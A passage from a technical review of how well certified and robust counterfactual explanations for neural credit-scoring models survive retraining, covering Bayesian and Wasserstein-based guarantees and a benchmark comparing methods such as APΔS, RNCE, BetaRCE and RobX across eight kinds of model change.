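The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which says that the probability of any event differs by at most √(K/2) between the two posteriors. Because a network's score lies between 0 and 1, its average also differs by at most √(K/2). The factor of 2 is therefore unnecessary, although Duell and Fan call the bound tight.

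In one example, a network for breast cancer data was trained on 95% of the data, then updated five times with another 1% each time, at a very low learning rate of 0.00001. The KL divergence was below 0.0005 for every update. The counterfactual's score stayed above 0.997, and its guaranteed minimum was between 0.9685 and 0.9832.

Larger updates soon make the guarantee useless. With c = 0.95, the guaranteed score falls below 0.5 once K exceeds about 0.10. Suppose the posterior treats 10,000 weights as independent and normally distributed, and an update shifts each weight's mean without changing its standard deviation. K then stays below 0.10 only if the typical shift is less than about 0.45% of that weight's standard deviation. Because K sums the changes across all the weights, each weight in a larger network has to change less to keep K below the same limit.

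PSCE therefore does limit the weights, but it limits their distribution rather than their individual values. Node order is a problem here too, because two posteriors concentrated around reordered versions of the same network give the same predictions but can have a very large KL divergence.

The next model must also be Bayesian, with a posterior close to the old one. The bank can only estimate K after the update, so it has to guess a limit on K when it gives the advice, as it does with δ. The theorem also covers only the average score across networks. If the bank deployed a single network drawn from a posterior with an average score of 0.95, the chance of rejecting the applicant could be as high as 10%.

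### Limits on the data

*Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, bounds how much the training data can change. It considers new data distributions within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the original (a Wasserstein ball). This distance is the smallest average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

If every customer's income rises by 2% of the full range, the Wasserstein distance is 0.02. It is also 0.02 if 2% of customers go from the lowest income to the highest and nobody else changes. The training bounds of Sosnin and colleagues depend on how many records change, which is all of them in the first case and 2% in the second.

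A bank may find a data limit easier to choose than a weight limit, since it can measure how far its customer data moved in past years without training any models. But incomes and debts might barely change during a recession while many more people with the same profile default. A distance based only on applicants' features would not reflect the extra defaults. To include repayment, the bank has to decide how much distance a change from "repaid" to "defaulted" adds, and the size of the ball depends on that choice.

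The guarantee then requires the next training set to lie inside the ball. Because the method samples possible shifts, the result is a probability, as with BetaRCE. It applies to the bank's next model only if the real shift resembles the sampled ones and the bank retrains in the same way.

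## Do certified counterfactuals survive actual retraining?

A bank cannot work out from any of these guarantees how often its advice will survive its own retraining. It has to retrain some networks and count how many counterfactuals stay valid. Researchers have done this for most of these methods, but each group chose its own changed models, so the bank can't decide which method to use by comparing, say, 100% validity in one paper with 90% in another.

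Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore tested counterfactuals from different methods on the same changed networks. Their benchmark, a preprint from September 2026, covers six robust methods and two baselines. Two of the six, RNCE and APΔS, certify counterfactuals against weight changes. RNCE picks training records that pass an exact check, while APΔS tests counterfactuals on random networks from the allowed set.

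### Eight kinds of model change

The benchmark uses four datasets: breast cancer (569 records, 30 features), diabetes (768 records, 8 features), wine quality (6,497 records, 11 features) and HELOC (8,291 records, 20 features). Kostrzewa and Zięba trained on half of each dataset and set aside a tenth as new data, a tenth for validation and the rest for testing. They trained five base networks per dataset, which had two hidden layers of 32 nodes and differed only in their random starting weights. Each method then had to produce a counterfactual for up to 250 test records that the base network rejected, for a total of 3,093 requests.

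For every base network, they built 25 changed networks of each of eight kinds, which made 200 per base network and 4,000 in total. They used none of these networks to tune the methods or generate counterfactuals. They tested every counterfactual on all 200 networks built from its base network, regardless of their accuracy.

To compare the kinds of change, they measured how many test predictions differed between each changed network and the base network. Unlike a distance between weights, this measure also works when the new network has a different number of nodes.

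| Kind of change | How the networks were made | Test predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Resampling the training records | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Changing the width and depth | 4.69% |
| New initialisation | Starting from different random weights | 4.57% |
| Label update | Flipping 1%, 5% or 10% of the training labels | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | Changing the optimiser, learning rate or weight decay | 3.10% |
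| Data addition | Adding 25% to 100% of the new data | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | Removing 1%, 5% or 10% of the training records | 1.87% |
| Bounded perturbation | Moving the weights at random by up to 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.95% |

Kostrzewa and Zięba point out that the certificates over weight changes cover the kind of change that alters predictions least. The 0.95% figure is an average over five radii (0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05), and the networks at the largest radius probably account for most of it.

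The share of changed predictions gives only a rough idea of how many counterfactuals will fail. Label updates moved the networks' scores by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.039 for bootstrap retraining, but changed fewer predictions. Many counterfactuals are also close to the decision boundary, whereas most test records are not.

### How many counterfactuals stayed valid

The next table gives each method's coverage, the share of requests for which it returned a counterfactual. It then gives, for each dataset, the empirical robustness averaged over all eight kinds of change, followed by the distance. The distance is the average change per feature, in multiples of that feature's typical spread in the training data. RobX appears with two settings, explained below.

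| Method | Coverage | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | 90.4–100% | 58.5%, 0.69 | 83.5%, 0.28 | 95.7%, 0.24 | 94.7%, 0.36 |
| RNCE | 100% | 98.5%, 1.57 | 97.9%, 1.34 | 98.9%, 0.86 | 99.2%, 0.95 |
| BetaRCE | 99.9–100% | 97.0%, 1.86 | 99.3%, 1.13 | 97.1%, 0.53 | 97.8%, 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced | 100% | 99.9%, 1.92 | 100%, 1.36 | 99.9%, 0.80 | 100%, 0.96 |
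| RobX, robustness-first | 100% | 100%, 2.62 | 100%, 2.32 | 100%, 1.30 | 100%, 1.37 |
| ROAR | 100% | 94.9%, 1.23 | 93.2%, 1.31 | 93.1%, 0.41 | 92.7%, 0.48 |
| RBR | 100% | 77.1%, 1.10 | 81.7%, 0.54 | 76.5%, 0.33 | 66.8%, 0.49 |
| Nearest training record | 100% | 94.8%, 1.55 | 85.9%, 1.20 | 82.0%, 0.72 | 83.1%, 0.86 |
| Plain gradient descent | 100% | 67.8%, 1.16 | 58.6%, 0.45 | 60.2%, 0.31 | 52.1%, 0.44 |

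Empirical robustness overstates ROAR's results because it leaves out counterfactuals that were invalid for the base network. On the wine data, only 72.8% of the counterfactuals ROAR returned were valid for the base network. On average, only 67.8% of the people who asked for a counterfactual would have received one that was valid for both the base network and the changed network.

Most methods' robustness also varied widely with the kind of change, which the averages don't show. For example, RBR's empirical robustness on the breast cancer data was 98% under bounded perturbations and 62% under bootstrap retraining. BetaRCE, Stępka and colleagues' method of testing counterfactuals on a sample of retrained models, stayed above 91% for every kind of change on every dataset. RNCE never fell below 95%, and RobX never fell below 99.4%.

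### Why APΔS failed on the breast cancer data

APΔS had the largest drop. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid under bounded perturbations, but only 16% did when the architecture changed and 11% when the network started from new random weights. Its average of 58.5% was lower than that of plain gradient descent, which isn't designed for robustness. Yet its certificates had held for 86% of the requests when checked on a fresh sample of random networks.

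The 94% doesn't show that the certificates failed either. Kostrzewa and Zięba had calibrated the radius for this dataset at about 0.0075. Three of the five perturbation radii (0.01, 0.02 and 0.05) are larger than that, so 15 of the 25 perturbed networks were outside the certified set. If every counterfactual was valid for the other 10 networks, about 90% were valid for these 15.

The 11% survival rate is harder to explain. Retraining from new starting weights changed the decision for fewer than 5% of ordinary test records, averaged over the four datasets, but invalidated 89% of these counterfactuals. If retraining had moved the boundary a little in a random direction, about half of them might have survived. The search probably ended where the base network's scores were unusually high, as with the nearest counterfactuals in Hamman and colleagues' experiments.

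The dataset may have made this worse. The base networks classified about 97% of the breast cancer test records correctly, averaged over the two classes, so the classes are well separated. When there is a gap with little data between two classes, networks can put the boundary in very different places within it without losing accuracy. APΔS stops soon after it crosses the base network's boundary, so its counterfactuals may not cross another network's boundary. Real records from the desired class are more likely to be on the far side of the gap, which would explain why 94.8% of the nearest training records stayed valid. Kostrzewa and Zięba did not test this explanation.

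The radius probably matters too. On the wine and HELOC data, where the calibrated radius was four to seven times as large, about 95% of APΔS's counterfactuals stayed valid. They survived more often than the nearest training records and were less than half as far from the original inputs. On these two datasets, APΔS balanced validity and distance better than most other methods, without using training records. The benchmark doesn't include the same generator without the sampling test, so it doesn't show how much the test contributed.

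A larger radius might have helped on the two small datasets. In Marzari and colleagues' own experiment on diabetes data, the radius was 0.11, more than ten times the calibrated one here, and all 50 counterfactuals survived one round of retraining, but their networks were much smaller. Kostrzewa and Zięba tried larger radii only in the small trial described earlier, where the radius was at least 0.62 and APΔS found no counterfactuals. They did not test radii between 0.01 and 0.62 on these datasets. A radius in that range could be large enough to protect the applicant and small enough for APΔS to find a counterfactual.

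### How much of RNCE's success is due to the certificate?

RNCE's certificates covered an even smaller radius, 0.005, but between 97.9% and 99.2% of its counterfactuals stayed valid. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the networks and warn that it is not a property of the certificate. They describe the figures as applying to retrained and redesigned networks, but the averages also include the bounded perturbations. Leaving those out would lower the figures by at most 0.3 percentage points.

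RNCE's robustness comes partly from its use of training records. Returning the nearest training record in the desired class raised empirical robustness by 22 to 31 percentage points over plain gradient descent, and adding RNCE's check raised it by another 4 to 17 points. Using training records therefore accounts for 56% to 88% of the total improvement, depending on the dataset.

But the check removed 71% of the remaining failures on the breast cancer data and 95% on HELOC, and RNCE's counterfactuals were only 1% to 19% farther from the applicant than the nearest training records. A bank that already uses training records as counterfactuals can therefore get this improvement with only a small increase in distance.

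This still doesn't show that the proof itself matters. A record that passes the check usually has a higher margin than one that fails, and a higher margin protects against many kinds of change to the model. A bank might get the same benefit by choosing the nearest record with a score above, say, 0.7.

RNCE's small radius is also stricter than it looks, because RNCE checks the worst change within the radius, while APΔS tests a random sample of changes. For a linear model with a fixed bias and 30 features that all equal 1, an exact certificate at a radius of 0.005 requires a margin of 0.15. A counterfactual with a margin of only 0.08 has an even chance of passing APΔS's sampling test at a radius of 0.0075. So RNCE may have required a larger safety margin than APΔS on the breast cancer data, even with a smaller radius.

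An experiment could separate these explanations by generating four sets of counterfactuals for the same people:

- the nearest training records, without a check
- the nearest training records that pass the check at 0.005
- the nearest points of any kind, found with a MILP, without a check
- the nearest points of any kind that pass the check at 0.005

The benchmark contains the first two sets. If the last set survived retraining about as often as RNCE's counterfactuals, the check would explain most of RNCE's survival rate. If the last set did as badly as APΔS on the breast cancer data, RNCE's use of training records would explain most of it. The experiment would also need a control group of training records chosen only for their high margin, with the margin threshold set so that their average distance matched that of RNCE's counterfactuals. If these records survived as often as RNCE's counterfactuals,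 the check would predict survival no better than the margin does, though only the check would provide a proof.

Kostrzewa and Zięba could do part of this without training more networks. RNCE stops at the nearest training record if that record passes the check, so the two methods should differ only for people whose nearest record fails. In an example comparison published with RobustX, 51.6% of the nearest records passed, and RNCE's counterfactuals were about 5% farther away on average. If the share is similar in the benchmark, it has plenty of both passing and failing records. Comparing records with equal margins would show whether those that pass the check survive more often.

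Jiang and colleagues' earlier results suggest that a certificate can work without training records if the radius is large enough. On HELOC, all of their MILP counterfactuals certified at a radius of 0.02 survived retraining, compared with 36% of the nearest training records.

### RobX, which has no certificate over weights

RobX had the highest empirical robustness on every dataset. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) introduced it for models such as XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. Retraining such a model on very similar data can change its parameters a lot, so a limit on parameter changes would be of little use. RobX looks at the model's scores instead. It draws random points around a counterfactual and calculates

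stability = average score − standard deviation of the scores.

A counterfactual's stability is the mean of the model's scores in its neighbourhood minus their standard deviation, so it is high when the scores are high and similar. If the scores average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the stability is 0.80. When the stability is below a chosen threshold, RobX moves the counterfactual towards a nearby training record that meets the threshold. T-Rex, described in the previous section, applies a similar idea to neural networks.

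Kostrzewa and Zięba used 1,000 random points per test and set the stability threshold separately for each base network. In the balanced setting, the threshold was the median stability of the training records in the desired class, so half of those records passed. In the robustness-first setting, only the most stable tenth passed. On HELOC, the thresholds were about 0.74 and 0.89, respectively.

The stricter setting raised empirical robustness by at most about 0.1 percentage points, but its counterfactuals were 36% to 71% farther from the applicant. With the balanced setting, the distance was 22% greater than RNCE's on the breast cancer data, almost the same on diabetes and HELOC, and 6% smaller on wine. It was 2.6 to 4.9 times APΔS's distance.

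The comparison between RobX and RNCE on those last three datasets resembles the control experiment suggested above, because both methods rely on training records and ask people for similar changes. RobX only checks the base network's scores, yet its counterfactuals survived slightly more often than RNCE's, which have an exact certificate. This suggests that high scores in the surrounding area explain much of RNCE's success too. However, RobX gives no proof for any set of networks, so a bank cannot use it to guarantee its advice.

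RobX's results also depend heavily on the threshold. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, which shares two authors with the benchmark, tested RobX with the lowest and the highest thresholds that gave every validation example a valid counterfactual. The new models were trained only on records absent from the base model's training data. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid, followed by the sum of the changes to all features.

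| Model and dataset | Lowest threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, diabetes | 77%, 0.55 | 93%, 1.45 |
| Neural network, HELOC | 79%, 1.39 | 97%, 3.35 |
| Logistic regression, diabetes | 41%, 0.58 | 74%, 1.67 |
| Logistic regression, HELOC | 43%, 1.30 | 99.6%, 4.68 |

The paper attributes the poor results at the low threshold to models whose scores don't match the true probabilities, since RobX relies on those scores. But the test was also harder than the benchmark's. BetaRCE's counterfactuals for neural networks stayed valid in 86% of cases on diabetes and 79% on HELOC, well below its results in the benchmark. When the new networks were trained on the original records as well as new ones, these rates rose to 97% and 93%.

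The experiment didn't include RNCE, APΔS or any other method with a certificate over weight changes, so these methods' high benchmark scores may not carry over to a network trained entirely on new customers.

### How demanding was the benchmark?

Retraining at a bank could easily change a network more than the benchmark did. To measure each kind of change separately, Kostrzewa and Zięba gave every changed network the same random seed as its base network, except in the new-initialisation group. A bank that retrains from scratch on new loans would change the starting weights and the data at once, a combination the benchmark doesn't include.

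The new data also came from the same source as the old data and added at most 20% to the training set. None of it reflects a recession, a new kind of customer or people changing their behaviour in response to the advice. Label updates are the closest substitute, but they flip outcomes at random, whereas a recession would affect some groups much more than others.

The retraining in this benchmark seems to have been mild. On HELOC, 83% of the nearest training records stayed valid, compared with 51% in Hamman and colleagues' experiment and 36% in Jiang and colleagues'. The networks and data preparation also differed, so milder retraining may not explain the whole gap.

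Random changes mostly cancel out, so the bounded perturbations are a weak test of a worst-case certificate. RNCE's proof covers the worst change up to 0.005. Between 0.005 and 0.05, the benchmark shows only that RNCE's counterfactuals usually withstand random changes.

As with APΔS's certificates, the averages don't show whether failures are concentrated in a few networks. RNCE's counterfactuals failed 2.1% of their tests on the diabetes data. Most of the 200 changed networks may have rejected a few counterfactuals each, or about 4 may have rejected all of them.

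All five base networks for a dataset were trained on the same records, so the variation between them doesn't show how the results would differ with another sample of customers. The datasets are small, with two classes and only numeric features. The benchmark also doesn't hold features such as age fixed, which matters most for methods that return other people's records. The code is public, but these results come from a single preprint.

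### Other tests of certified methods

Turbal and colleagues provide the closest independent comparison in their 2026 tests of ElliCE. They counted a counterfactual as robust only if every network in a group accepted it, which is stricter than the average used in the benchmark, but they tuned each method for the kind of change they then tested. They also discarded retrained networks that fitted the training data much worse than the base network, while Kostrzewa and Zięba kept every retrained network.

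For training records certified with the interval abstraction, the two studies agree that nearly all survive retraining from new seeds.

The results for PROPLACE, which searches for the nearest certified counterfactual in a region of realistic data, were much worse. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that were robust on diabetes data, followed by the average Euclidean distance:

| Method | New seeds | Random noise on the weights | Deliberate perturbation |
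|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 98%, 2.15 | 99%, 3.05 | 98%, 3.22 |
| PROPLACE | 48%, 2.01 | 19%, 2.01 | 8%, 2.01 |
| ROAR | 86%, 1.86 | 40%, 1.86 | 31%, 1.86 |
| T-Rex | 94%, 2.47 | 90%, 4.18 | 94%, 4.18 |

In the original PROPLACE experiments, every counterfactual survived retraining. The 48% here is an average across four test splits with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points, so most counterfactuals must have survived in some splits and most must have failed in others. PROPLACE's distance was the same in all three tests, even though Turbal and colleagues tuned its radius for each. Perhaps no larger radius in the range they searched gave better results.

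A usable radius was also hard to find on data about Parkinson's disease. PROPLACE began to fail at radii above 0.001 on a network with two hidden layers of 32 nodes, the same hidden layers as in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark. In that benchmark, RNCE found certified counterfactuals for every request at a radius of 0.005, although on different data. A bank therefore can't assume a radius that works for one network will be achievable for another.

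Counterfactuals from PROPLACE and ROAR survived retraining better than they survived changes to the weights, the opposite of what the benchmark would suggest. Kostrzewa and Zięba moved weights in random directions by no more than 0.05, whereas Turbal and colleagues pushed them in damaging directions until the training loss had risen by about 10%. A weight change can thus be the mildest test or the hardest, depending on its size and direction. The certified training records did well even under Turbal and colleagues' perturbations.

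Turbal and colleagues also trained the base model on one part of each dataset and the new models on the rest. They report that ElliCE matched or outperformed the other methods. They call this a data shift, but both parts came from the same dataset, so the new models were trained on data from different people, not from a different economy. Duell and Fan tested much smaller updates and compared their method only with other Bayesian ones.

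A method can also score 100% because retraining did not change the model. This happened with every method when Turbal and colleagues retrained logistic regression models with new seeds, since the training procedure returns the same model whatever the seed. When they retrained the same type of model on new records, RobX at its lowest threshold kept only 41% to 43% of its counterfactuals valid.
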